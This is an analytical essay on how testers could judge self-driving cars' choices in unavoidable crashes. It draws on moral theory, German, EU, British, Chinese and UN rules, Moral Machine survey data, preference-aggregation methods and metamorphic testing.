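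Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values covers everything people consider important in life, not just morality. He arranges values along four dimensions: openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation (which includes security and tradition) and self-transcendence (concern for others). According to Dignum's *Responsible Autonomy* (2017), the main finding is that values are quite consistent across cultures, but cultures rank them differently. She expects people who put hedonism (the pursuit of pleasure) first to favour protecting a car's passenger, while those who put benevolence first may favour protecting pedestrians.

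This prediction equates what people want with what they think is right. Someone may value pleasure highly and still believe that a car ought to protect pedestrians. The Moral Machine offers the prediction little support, because its three clusters hardly differed in how strongly they preferred pedestrians over passengers. Critics also question using Schwartz's questionnaires to compare countries, since people in different countries may use the same rating scale differently.

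Even people who rank their values the same way can disagree about what a car should do in a crash. Two people may both put fairness first, but one may think it requires the car to ignore age, while the other thinks it gives a child the right to live as long as an elderly person already has. Evidence of shared values therefore does not show that people would accept the same rule for cars. Nor does it show that the values are correct, since that would again mean inferring what is right from what people believe.

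### Why a tester may still need agreement

Even if universalism is true and there is one correct answer about the boy and the adult, a tester cannot use that answer without knowing what it is. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) makes this point about benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI systems. Anyone who scores a system's ethics assumes that there are moral facts and that people can know them. Universalism means only that moral facts, if there are any, hold for everyone.

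Disagreement can be a reason to doubt that people know what the universal moral standards are. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that a belief is not knowledge if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than that you are. Suppose two testers know the same arguments and watch the same simulated crash, in which a car hits a boy. One fails the car and the other passes it. At most one of them can be right, but neither has grounds to trust their own judgement over the other's. McGrath's argument applies only to questions on which opinion is fairly evenly divided, so testers could still rely on a principle that hardly anyone rejects.

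Some cases may not have a correct answer. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises researchers for using moral dilemmas as a ground truth for testing algorithms, arguing that a dilemma is a situation with no ethical option. This argument does not seem to apply to every case in which a car must hit someone, because hitting one person may well be better than hitting five. It is more convincing in the case of the boy and the adult, where people can give a good reason for either choice.

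Even a tester who knew the correct answer might have no right to impose it. Himmelreich argues that developers should not rush to build even a correct moral theory into cars, because people should be free, within limits, to act on their own moral beliefs. He also thinks people often disagree for good reasons, since they have different experiences and most issues are complex. Even if everyone agreed that eating meat is wrong, they could still deny that a private company has the authority to regulate it. Rules for cars affect everyone on the road, so he treats them as collective decisions that need a legitimate procedure, such as government regulation or public participation.

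Conversely, testers can use an agreed standard even if universalism is false. People can agree on a rule without believing that it expresses a moral truth, as they do about which side of the road to drive on, and a tester can check whether a car follows it. A pass would show only that the car obeyed the rule. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* concludes that benchmarking ethics would be impossible if moral realism were false, because there would be no ground truth, but this is true only of tests meant to show that a car's behaviour is objectively right.

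## What do laws and official guidelines settle?

If lawmakers had decided what a car should do in an unavoidable collision, a tester could take the expected behaviour from the law, as with a speed limit, and leave the moral dispute to others. Germany, Britain, China and the United Nations have all written rules or guidelines for automated driving. A tester can use such a rule as an oracle only if it identifies some behaviour as wrong and the tester can recognise that behaviour in a trace. The existing rules often meet both conditions for ordinary driving, but rarely for a choice between victims.

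### The German ethics rules

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car executives and a Catholic bishop to draw up ethical guidelines for automated driving. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules. The rules had no legal force, but the government later based a law on them.

Rule 7 requires a car in an unavoidable accident to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. This is the easiest of the commission's crash rules to test. A car fails if it swerves to spare a dog and hits a pedestrian that it had detected. Small risks are harder to judge, because any swerve around a dog slightly endangers somebody and the rule sets no threshold for acceptable risk. The commission recognised that damage to property can hurt people indirectly, for example through an oil spill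 or the collapse of a city's power grid. It adopted the simple rule anyway, because carmakers could implement it and it seemed likely to prevent the most harm in most cases.

Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. A tester can check this by running the same unavoidable-collision scenario twice, with a boy and an adult swapping places between runs. If the car spares the boy both times, age may be affecting its choice. But a boy is also smaller, harder to detect and less predictable than an adult, so the tester has to rule out these other explanations before failing the car.

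The commission's view on the number of victims is much harder to test. Rule 9 forbids "offsetting" victims against one another, but says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. To reconcile the two, the commission distinguishes between programming a car in advance, when nobody knows who the victims will be, and choosing between identifiable people. Suppose a car is heading for five people and could swerve into one. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the six has a 5/6 chance of dying if the car stays on course and a 1/6 chance if it swerves. Before the crash, all six therefore have a reason to want a car that swerves. The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk even though it harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

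The argument works only if the programming reduces everyone's risk equally, as the commission requires. Cars that always spared the larger group could shift danger onto cyclists, who usually ride alone and so would more often be the one person than one of the five. A tester would have to check this over a whole fleet, because no single trace shows how the cars distribute risk.

The commission nevertheless refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It cites a 2006 judgment on hijacked aircraft, in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled out sacrificing innocent people to save others. Yet if several people are already in immediate danger, the commission thinks it may be reasonable to choose the course that kills the fewest people. Its members could not fully agree on this and called for further study. A tester could therefore cite the report to justify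 either passing or failing a car that swerves into one person to save five.

Rule 9 also protects people uninvolved in creating the risk. In Tang and colleagues' example of two pedestrians and two passengers, this seems to favour the pedestrians. But the commission also says a car's user has no duty to die for others, so it does not clearly require the car to hit the wall. The answer depends on whether a pedestrian on a crossing counts as uninvolved and whether a car that brakes in its lane "sacrifices" the people in front of it, and the rule defines neither term.

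According to Rule 8, nobody can program a decision between one human life and another in a way that is ethically beyond question. The commission points out that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may still find the driver blameless. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, warns against using such criminal-law cases as a model for programming. In 1915 the lawyer Josef Kohler imagined a driver who cannot stop and can only choose whom to hit, and concluded that a court should not punish him. Kohler's conclusion settles whether the driver is guilty but not which way he should have steered, and a developer has to decide that before any crash.

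### What Germany made binding

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of July 2021 added several sections to the Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). Section 1e requires a self-driving vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the vehicle cannot avoid damaging one legally protected interest or another, the system must consider how important each is, with human life first. If every option endangers a human life, the system may not favor anyone because of personal characteristics.

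Kirchmair notes that lawmakers adopted the ban on using personal characteristics but left out the ban on offsetting victims. They also did not require cars to save the larger group. An explanatory memorandum published by the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, defends general rules on the grounds that any attempt to regulate individual dilemmas would leave gaps.

Even without a rule on numbers, either choice may still be unlawful. Kirchmair reports that most German legal scholars interpret the constitution's guarantee of human dignity as a strict ban on offsetting lives against one another. A tester who passed every car that saved the larger group would be assuming that these scholars are wrong.

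A 2022 decree added a rule about passengers, which Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule" because it responded to a company representative's announcement that self-driving Mercedes cars would put their occupants first. According to the text reproduced by Verkehrslexikon, a car that can save its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's lives may not treat protecting those people as less important.

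This rules out a program that always favours passengers, but a car may still protect the people outside first, choose at random or always stay in its lane. A single crash that kills the pedestrians therefore doesn't prove that the car favours its passengers. A tester would need many scenarios in which passengers and pedestrians face equal danger, varying which group dies if the car stays on course. If the car saved its passengers in all 20 of 20 such tests, random choice would be a very unlikely explanation, because it would produce that result only about once in a million times (1/2²⁰).

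The decree is much more precise about ordinary driving. A car that gives way must normally stay more than three seconds from a collision with the vehicle that has priority. A vehicle carrying standing or unbelted passengers must normally not accelerate at more than 2.4 m/s² on level ground. A program can check both limits in a trace.

To approve a vehicle, Germany's motor transport authority chooses test scenarios from a catalogue that the manufacturer supplies, and the tests must include driving in real traffic. Testers cannot stage a deadly choice in real traffic, so they would need a simulator or dummies on a track to test the passenger rule. According to the Bundestag memorandum, authorities could not yet check every technical requirement, and for those they could not check, the manufacturer's own declaration was to be enough for a transitional period.

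### European recommendations and ISO guidance

In 2020, an independent expert group advising the European Commission made 20 recommendations, including a proposal to handle dilemmas through the way cars distribute risk before a crash, instead of programming them to choose whom to hit. The group considered a car's behaviour in a dilemma acceptable if the car had followed the relevant legal and ethical principles throughout and no reasonable earlier action could have prevented the dilemma. A tester can check much of this, such as how fast the car approached a crossing and how much room it left for a cyclist. But the group also wanted cars to reduce inequalities in risk between road users, and someone still has to decide how much extra protection a cyclist should get.

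The technical rules that the European Union adopted in 2022 for approving fully automated vehicles closely resemble the German ones. The EU rules forbid weighting lives by personal characteristics, and also forbid ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside.

ISO 39003, published in 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives guidance on the ethical questions that designers should consider, but not on what a car should decide. An auditor could use it to check whether a manufacturer had thought about passengers and pedestrians, but it does not help a tester judge whether a simulated car was right to hit one person rather than another.

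### Britain, China and the United Nations

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). It requires the government to issue safety principles under which self-driving cars will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The government published ten draft principles in June 2026 and consulted on them until September. The full regulatory framework is expected in late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

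The consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out draft principles for how a car should behave. Under these, it should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, be predictable and take particular care around the people most at risk. No principle deals directly with a choice between victims. The closest is the sixth, under which cars should minimise the potential for harm and avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users.

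These two aims can conflict. Suppose human drivers kill 80 car occupants and 20 cyclists a year on certain roads, and self-driving cars would kill 20 occupants and 30 cyclists. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 50, but the cyclists' risk would rise by half. The principle seems to count against these cars, but it does not define "disproportionate", so a tester could not say how large an increase would be too much.

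The government considered a numerical safety target and left it out, partly because early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one. If fatal crashes happen at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is about e^(−*nr*). Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it is safer, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, which makes *nr* about 3. Crashes with a real choice between victims are presumably much rarer, so road data could hardly show how cars make that choice.

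Participants in government workshops found "careful and competent" ambiguous. The consultation paper mentions that the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a stricter definition, based on a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. This would help with ordinary driving, but not with deciding whose life matters more, because being a good driver doesn't qualify someone to make that decision.

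China's science ministry issued ethical guidelines for developing automated driving in July 2025. They give priority to human life inside and outside the vehicle (Li, 2025, *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving*). Under the guidelines, a system facing an unavoidable accident should respect life and look for ways to minimise harm. Gong Ke, a member of the ethics committee responsible, says the technology must take the public's values into account (quoted in Wang and Liu, 2025, *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation*).

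The principles of protecting everyone and minimising harm do not settle what a self-driving car should do when two passengers and two pedestrians are in equal danger. *Innovation and Balance of Legal Regulation and Ethical Governance in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a study of Chinese law, argues that this conflict needs a clearer rule.

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted its global rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The British consultation paper gives early 2027 as the expected date for them to come into force. GlobalAutoRegs lists the new regulation as number 185, covering cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls for further refinement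 as the technology matures.

Like the British draft, the UN regulation uses a competent and careful human driver as its general standard. Manufacturers must also set up a safety management system, monitor their vehicles on the road and present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

### The rules compared

In the table, "no rule" means the text does not directly address the point, and "open" means the general principles described above could support more than one answer. The UN column covers only the competent-driver standard, not the regulation's detailed technical requirements.

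| | German ethics rules | German act and decree | British draft principles | Chinese guidelines | UN driver standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Advice | Binding | Draft of June 2026 | Ethical guidance | Adopted, due in force in early 2027 |
| Human life over animals | Yes | Human life comes first | No rule | Human life comes first | Open |
| Personal features | Forbidden | Forbidden | No rule for choosing victims | Open | Open |
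| Number of victims | Commission divided | No rule | Minimise potential harm | Minimise harm | Open |
| Passengers against others | No sacrifice of uninvolved people | Others may not rank below passengers | Minimise risk to both | Protect both | Open |
| People breaking traffic rules | No rule | No rule | No rule | Open | Open |

The ban on considering personal features is the clearest of these rules and applies most directly to choosing between victims. "Minimise harm" seems equally clear when the choice is between one person and five, but it doesn't settle what to do when the numbers are equal or how to compare one death with several serious injuries.

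The last row matters in Pölzler's case, where a boy crosses against the signal and an adult crosses legally. Under German law, the car may not use the boy's age as a reason to spare him. It is unclear whether the car may spare the adult for obeying the signal, because crossing illegally is an action and may not count as a personal characteristic. The commission's protection for uninvolved people might also favour the adult, if stepping into traffic makes the boy partly responsible for the risk. British self-driving cars would have to follow traffic law, but this does not mean that they should punish pedestrians who break it.

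### What is an unreasonable risk?

The UN regulation requires manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. Engineers can estimate the probability and severity of a harm from tests and accident data, but these estimates do not show whether the risk is reasonable.

Suppose one program for a fleet is expected to lead to ten deaths a year, all among passengers, and another to eight, all among pedestrians. The second is safer overall, but someone who thinks passengers should bear the risks of their own journey may still consider it unreasonable. More accurate estimates would not end this disagreement, because both sides already accept the numbers.

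ISO 26262, a standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, defines an unreasonable risk as one that people judge unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". The German decree accepts compliance with this standard as evidence that a manufacturer's safety methods are up to date. Most of the standard concerns malfunctions such as a failed sensor, where almost everyone agrees that less risk is better. But when a working car has to distribute risk between people, the definition doesn't settle which risks are acceptable, because it relies on society's moral views, and people disagree about those.

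It also leaves open which society's views count. UN vehicle regulations normally rely on mutual recognition, so an approval in one country is valid in others that apply the same regulation. If the authorities in one country consider a way of distributing risk reasonable, cars programmed that way could end up in countries where most people disagree.

A vague standard can still be useful. Courts have long used words like "reasonable" for situations that lawmakers could not foresee, and a manufacturer that has to write a safety case must at least state and defend its choices. But a person, acting as a human oracle, has to judge whether the argument is convincing, and two assessors with different moral views may reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

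### Where the rules conflict with public preferences

A car that spared the young over the old would fail a test based on German law. Moral Machine respondents in every country tended to prefer sparing the young, but in some surveys that offered the option of ignoring age, majorities chose it. The rules can still protect children in other ways. The German decree requires cars to adapt their speed near schools, and under the British draft principles, cars should be considerate around children. A car that slows down outside a school makes a crash less likely without treating a child's life as more valuable than an adult's. Extra care and favouritism become hard to tell apart only in the last moments before a crash. A tester who applies the German ban on favouring people by age has to decide when the collision became unavoidable, because the car may take extra care around a child until then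 but may not favour the child afterwards.

The conflict over the number of victims is sharper, because people want to save more lives in almost every survey. Kirchmair argues that this should make lawmakers elsewhere hesitate to copy the German approach. In Kirchmair's view, the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights does not forbid cars that save the larger group, and governments' duty to protect life counts in favour of minimising harm. The Austrian legal scholar Iris Eisenberger, however, considers such programming a violation of human dignity.

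The commission's argument about equal risk is a better reason to save the larger group than public support is, because it is based on the interests of everyone who might be hit, including the person who dies. It would not justify a program that made cyclists or people who travel alone bear more of the danger.

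## Why does moral disagreement leave a test without a verdict?

Existing laws and guidelines rarely settle which of two people a car should have spared. A tester can write a program that passes or fails the car for every such crash, but another program that follows different moral views just as faithfully may return the opposite verdict on the same crash. Nothing in the trace shows which verdict is right.

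### The oracle as a formula

An oracle for these crashes has to look at the scenario *s* as well as the trace π, because the trace records what the car did but not what else it could have done. Evans and colleagues treat an oracle as a program that turns a trace into a score. A moral oracle can likewise score each manoeuvre *a* that was open to the car:

score(*a*) = *w*₁*x*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*x*₂(*a*) + …

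Each *x* describes the people whom the manoeuvre spares (for example, 1 if they are young and 0 if they are not), and each weight *w* sets how much that attribute counts. If the car chose manoeuvre *c*, then

O(*s*, π) = pass if highest available score − score(*c*) ≤ *t*, and fail otherwise.

The tolerance *t* is the largest shortfall that the tester accepts.

Suppose a child is crossing against the signal, an elderly person is crossing legally, and the car can avoid hitting only one of them. The weights below are invented for illustration, and the tolerance is zero.

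| | Place X | Place Y | Average of X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for youth (score for sparing the child) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Weight for lawfulness (score for sparing the elderly person) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Verdict on a car that spares the child | Pass | Fail | Pass |

If people in X think a car that can't save both should spare a child over an elderly person, and people in Y think the opposite, no car can pass the test in both places. Averaging the weights people give to each life produces a single verdict, but it overrides the view held in Y.

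### Four moral choices

The tester has to decide which attributes count. If the oracle excludes age, as German law would require, only lawfulness is left and the car that spares the child fails in both places. If it excludes lawfulness too, both options score zero and every car passes. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used Moral Machine answers to build a decision system with 23 features, some of which reflect gender and profession. They concede that many people would object to these features and that the list leaves out the probability and severity of harm. Surveys offer less help with probability and severity because, as Cecchini and colleagues point out, most studies have used sacrificial dilemmas and few have asked how cars should distribute risk in everyday traffic.

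Liu, Luo and Sheng (2024), in *Applying AVWEWM to ethical decision-making during autonomous vehicle crashes*, used one survey to calculate two sets of weights for attributes such as lawfulness and the number of people. Their basic method gives more weight to attributes that vary more across the survey's dilemmas, so the result depends partly on which dilemmas the researchers wrote. It gave the number of people a weight of 0.20 and lawfulness 0.17. A second method, which also takes into account how large the majority was in each dilemma, gave 0.10 and 0.25. If a car must hit either two jaywalkers or one person who is crossing legally, it would spare the two under the first set of weights and the one under the second. Yet the two sets matched the majority's answers almost equally well, in 34 and 35 of 40 test dilemmas, so agreement with the public on a few dozen cases doesn't determine the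 weights.

The tolerance matters just as much. With *t* = 0.1, the car that spares the child passes in both X and Y, while a car that spares the elderly person still fails in X. With *t* = 0.3, both cars pass everywhere, so the test can no longer fail any car. Some tolerance is sensible even in ordinary driving. Watanabe and Wolf (2018), in *Verisimilar Percept Sequences Tests for Autonomous Driving Intelligent Agent Assessment*, point out that changing lanes and braking can both be right when an obstacle ahead suddenly stops, so a test that compares the car with a single "correct" model is biased. But in a choice between victims, the tolerance sets how far a car may depart from what people think is right, and engineering does not determine what its value should be.

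Finally, the tester has to decide whose judgement to use. Candidates include the people where the car drives, its buyers, a regulator and the researchers. Watanabe and Wolf would leave these decisions to local state agencies rather than manufacturers. Liu and colleagues relied on majority opinion, but their own moral view also helped them judge which weights were better. They call it unreasonable that their basic method gave age a weight above 10%, because age is a personal feature.

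### When do two places disagree?

X and Y agree when two pedestrians differ only in age or only in lawfulness, and when a child is crossing legally and an adult illegally. They disagree only when the child is crossing illegally and the adult legally, because youth counts twice as much as lawfulness in X but only three quarters as much in Y.

Most countries in the Moral Machine data also share the strong preferences but differ in how strongly they hold them. For those preferences, a test that varies one attribute at a time should get the same verdict nearly everywhere, but a test that combines attributes may get different verdicts in different countries.

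Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, derive how often two sets of weights disagree. They treat each set as an arrow whose coordinates are the weights. A pair of options is another arrow, the difference between their attributes, and a place prefers the first option if this arrow lies on the same side as its own. Two places disagree when the difference falls on the favourable side for one and the unfavourable side for the other. If the angle between their weights is θ, this happens in two wedges of θ each, out of a full circle of 360°. If differences in all directions are equally likely,

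share of pairs on which they disagree = 2θ / 360° = θ / 180°.

For X and Y,

cos θ = (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4) / (√0.45 × √0.25) ≈ 0.89,

so θ is about 27° and the two places disagree on about 15% of random pairs.

Testers don't choose scenarios at random, however. X and Y would never disagree on tests that each vary one attribute, but they would always disagree on crashes like the one with the child and the elderly person. How often moral disagreement affects verdicts therefore depends as much on which scenarios testers choose as on people's moral views.

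### Why an AMCE is not a weight

The Moral Machine's average marginal component effects (AMCEs) are not suitable as the weights, although there is one for each attribute in each of 130 countries. An AMCE measures the difference in how often people spare one side, not how much that side is worth to them. Noothigattu and colleagues give the example of people who prefer a young patient to an old one with a probability of 0.9. This does not mean that society values the young patient nine times as much.

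An AMCE also depends on the mix of dilemmas shown. The worldwide figure of 0.49 for age averages over comparisons of children with adults, adults with elderly people, and children with elderly people, so it is not specifically the effect of sparing a child instead of a pensioner. If the website had more often shown young jaywalkers against law-abiding older people, respondents would have had more reason to spare the older people, and the AMCE for age would have been lower even with the same moral views.

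The average marginal component effect (AMCE) can even have the opposite sign to the majority's preference, as *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows for surveys of voters. Suppose 40% of people always save the young, while the other 60% slightly favour the old but give more weight to other details, and so save the old in 55% of dilemmas. The young survive in 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 45% = 67% of choices. The AMCE is 0.67 − 0.33 = 0.34 in favour of the young, even though most people would save the older person if everything else were equal.

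A better method is to fit weights directly to people's choices. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) did this with 15 million Moral Machine choices between groups of pedestrians. Its basic model added up a value for each character and subtracted penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. This model predicted 75.6% of choices. Adding many combinations of attributes raised the figure only to 76.8%, the same as a neural network achieved.

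Simple addition is therefore a good approximation on average, but it fails badly in some kinds of crash. When a person was crossing illegally in the car's lane and an animal was crossing legally in the other, the two penalties together outweighed the extra value of a human life. In one such case the model predicted that 70% of respondents would hit the person, but only 30% did, so an oracle with these weights would have failed a car for saving the person.

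Summing weights also fails in some cases involving children. Adding the same adult to both sides should not change the difference between the sums, but Agrawal and colleagues found in the Moral Machine data that it affected respondents' choices when the children's side was crossing illegally. They largely confirmed this in a new experiment. Respondents penalised a child crossing alone less than a child with an adult, perhaps because they don't hold children responsible for breaking the rules. In the example of X and Y, a weight for lawfulness based mainly on adults could therefore count too heavily against the child.

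No set of weights can match everyone's choices. Agrawal and colleagues calculated that even someone who knew how respondents as a group had answered each dilemma could predict at most about 80% of individual choices. The remaining choices, about a fifth or more, went against the majority's answer to the same dilemma, though some may have been careless clicks.

### The girl crossing on red

Liu and colleagues included a dilemma much like the example of X and Y. A little girl is crossing on red in the car's lane, and an elderly woman is crossing on green in the lane beside it. The car can go straight and hit the girl or swerve and hit the woman. In the survey, 86% of respondents chose to go straight. Tang and colleagues interpret this as a societal consensus in favour of people who obey traffic laws.

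The Moral Machine results seem to support the opposite conclusion. The average effect (AMCE) is larger for age than for lawfulness, so someone who used the AMCEs as weights would expect most people to save the girl.

The sample could explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues work in Nanchang and surveyed 1,006 teachers, students and their relatives, so the respondents were probably Chinese. China belongs to the Eastern cluster, where the preference for the young is weaker. Each respondent judged 15 of the 116 dilemmas, so each dilemma received about 130 answers, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Chance therefore cannot explain a majority of 86%, but the answers of 130 people from one narrow group are weak evidence of a consensus in society.

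Some respondents may also have wanted the car to stay in its lane, whoever was in its path. The Moral Machine assigned the lanes at random, so this preference cancels out of its figure for age. In the dilemma with the girl, however, going straight also means sparing the law-abiding person. Still, the majority of Liu's respondents chose to swerve in 17 of the 40 test dilemmas.

A rough calculation suggests that these two explanations are not enough. Imagine a country with the weakest national preference for the young in the Moral Machine data (66% of choices), the strongest for people crossing legally (73%) and the strongest for staying on course (55%). If the odds simply multiply, the odds of sparing the woman are

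(0.73/0.27) × (0.55/0.45) ÷ (0.66/0.34) ≈ 1.7,

or about 63%. Liu and colleagues found 86%.

The remaining gap may come from the simplicity of the dilemma, in which only age, the signal and the lane differ. Most people in the large majority could have only a mild preference, as in Bigman and Gray's forced choice between women and men.

Liu and colleagues also re-analysed Moral Machine data and found almost equal preferences for young people (73.6%) and people crossing legally (74.8%). This would bring the two surveys closer together, but equal preferences would still predict a nearly even split. They used 1,048,575 rows, exactly the number that fits below the header in an Excel sheet, so they may have analysed only the beginning of a much larger file.

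Repeating the dilemma with the girl and the woman's lanes swapped would show how much of the 86% reflects a preference for going straight. Until someone does this, a tester who fails a car for sparing the girl cannot tell whether the car went against people's respect for the law or their dislike of swerving.

### Pooling judgements by vote

Noothigattu and colleagues think cars can make such decisions without agreed moral principles if they aggregate people's opinions. Their method has four steps:

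1. Ask people to compare pairs of outcomes.
2. Estimate a set of weights for each person from their answers.
3. Average these weights over everyone.
4. In a crash, choose the option with the highest score under the average weights.

Averaging is intended only for cases in which every technical solution has failed and the law does not determine the choice. A tester could use the same average as an oracle and fail any car that chose a different option.

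They applied the method to 18 million comparisons by 1.3 million Moral Machine users. They also proved that, if preferences fit their model, a designer could choose among many common voting rules without changing the result. In 3,000 simulated decisions between two options, the average weights gave the same result as a vote among the users' individual models 98.2% of the time.

This figure shows that averaging is a good shortcut for the vote, but not that the individual models are accurate. Each user made about 14 comparisons, which is very few for estimating 23 weights. In a simulation with only ten weights, 30 comparisons per voter gave the right winner 84% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out over many voters, and report that later work improved the models by assuming that people's weights are similar.

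Averaging also lets strong preferences outvote weak ones. In X, youth exceeds lawfulness by 0.3, while in Y lawfulness exceeds youth by only 0.1. If a share *q* of the population lives in X, the average favours the child when

0.3*q* − 0.1(1 − *q*) > 0,

which means whenever *q* is more than a quarter. The car that spares the child would pass even if 70% of people lived in Y. This might be fair if people in X really cared more, but the size of the weights is a poor measure of that. Multiplying Y's weights by four would leave every verdict in Y unchanged, as long as the tolerance is zero, but would turn the average against the child (0.9 to 0.95). In the model that Noothigattu and colleagues use, people who choose more consistently get larger weights, so they count for more.

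Feffer and colleagues remove this effect by giving every set of weights the same length. They find that even when everyone answers honestly, a minority wins less than its share of disputes, and the shortfall grows as the angle between the groups' weights widens. By their formula, a minority of 30% would win 29.7% of disputes if the groups were as close as X and Y, but only 21% if the angle were 120°. The unfairness is therefore small on average for countries that mostly share the same preferences, but in any single type of crash they disagree about, the same side loses every time.

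People could also exaggerate their preferences. If respondents in Y reported weights of 0 for youth and 0.7 for lawfulness, the average with X would be 0.3 and 0.5, and the car that spares the child would fail. Respondents in X could then exaggerate in return. Feffer and colleagues prove that when two groups respond to each other this way, the majority wins every dispute if the process settles. If the groups are similar in size and nearly opposed, it may never settle. Moral Machine users had little reason to exaggerate, because nothing depended on their answers, but voters choosing the standard for real cars would have a reason.

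Drawing one person at random and using their weights would remove the incentive to lie and give each group its fair share of wins. Economists have criticised such lotteries for leaving too much to chance, and a lottery is especially unsuitable for a test because the same trace could pass on one draw and fail on the next. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) instead learns one model per country and has the models vote on a series of decisions. If the voting rule compensates countries for earlier defeats, the correct verdict on one crash can depend on the crashes before it, so a tester could no longer judge a trace on its own.

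### What this costs a tester

Without a common standard, a manufacturer may need a separate test suite for each market. Watanabe and Wolf already recommend a separate dataset for each region to test a car's perception, because buildings, clothes and animals differ. Moral tests need not use separate simulated drives for each market. The language that Evans and colleagues designed keeps the oracle separate from the simulator and the driving software, so a tester can score one trace with many sets of weights. But if the car has local settings, the tester has to repeat the drives for each setting because the traces will differ. Someone also has to survey people in each market and update the weights when opinions change.

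Using one standard everywhere takes less work but causes false alarms. Suppose a car follows Y's weights perfectly and a tester checks it against X's weights in 1,000 random scenarios. The car will fail about 150 of them, although it did nothing wrong by local standards. The same test would pass a car that made the wrong choice for Y in all 150. Search programs could make this worse because they look for scenarios close to failure, so they may concentrate on the crashes that people judge differently.

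Tang and colleagues leave it to later analysis to find which module caused a moral failure. If a car in Y spares the child, it may have misread the signal or failed to detect the elderly person, and engineers can fix either fault. But it may also have recognised everything correctly and done what its designers intended. The engineers will then find no defect in the software, and the only way to make the car pass is to change its moral priorities or the oracle's.

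## Can a test rely only on principles that nearly everyone shares?

Tang and colleagues try to avoid such disputes by testing a car only against four principles that they consider widely shared: equal treatment, humans before animals, fewer casualties, and regard for traffic rules. There is strong evidence that people favour putting humans before animals, and most people want fewer casualties. But people disagree about whether equal treatment should extend to age, and about whether someone who breaks a traffic rule deserves less protection. Tang and colleagues' simulated crashes also need more runs before anyone can tell whether the car violated a principle.

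### How metamorphic testing works

Suppose a simulated car drives along a road at 50 km/h by day, and nobody can say whether that is exactly the right speed. The tester reruns the simulation at night with everything else unchanged. One metamorphic relation in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) requires the car to slow down at night, so it passes at 45 km/h and fails at 55. The tester doesn't need to know the right speed for either drive.

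The drive by day is the source test, and the drive by night is the follow-up test. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier use of this method on Apollo, driving software made by the Chinese company Baidu. Two researchers altered the data from a laser scanner, compared what the software detected before and after the change, and found previously unknown faults.

Passing such a test proves less than failing it. *MarMot* (2023), which applies metamorphic relations while a car is driving, points out that satisfying a relation does not guarantee correct behaviour. A car that drives through a city at 150 km/h by day and 140 km/h by night satisfies the relation that it should drive more slowly at night.

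Relations also hold only under certain conditions. According to another relation in the 2025 study, a car that is avoiding an obstacle should keep its steering unchanged when the tester adds other road users. This makes sense if they are standing on the pavement, but if they are in the lane the car is swerving into, the car would run them over. In a moral test, the tester therefore has to make a moral decision about which changes should affect the car's behaviour.

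### The four principles and their sources

Tang and colleagues name four general sources for their principles: the Moral Machine, the German ethics commission's guidelines, moral foundations theory and Schwartz's theory of basic values.

| Principle | Support cited |
|---|---|
| Treat different individuals equally | Fairness in moral foundations theory; the German ban on distinctions by personal features |
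| Protect human life before animal life | The Moral Machine; the German guidelines |
| Minimise total casualties | The Moral Machine; the safety aims of automated driving; planning software that already reduces overall risk |
| Take traffic conditions into account | The survey in which 86% chose to hit a girl crossing on red instead of a woman crossing on green |

None of the four principles relies specifically on Schwartz's theory. Testers may add further rules as long as these are "universally recognized and widely accepted", but Tang and colleagues do not say how much agreement a rule needs.

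### From principles to formulas

Tang and colleagues turn each principle into a formula about a scenario *s* and the trace π(*s*) that the car produces in it. The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means that if the condition on the left holds, the one on the right must hold too.

**Equal treatment.**

∀ *s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ: *r*(*s*ᵢ) = *r*(*s*ⱼ) ∧ *p*(*s*ᵢ) ≠ *p*(*s*ⱼ) → π(*s*ᵢ) = π(*s*ⱼ)

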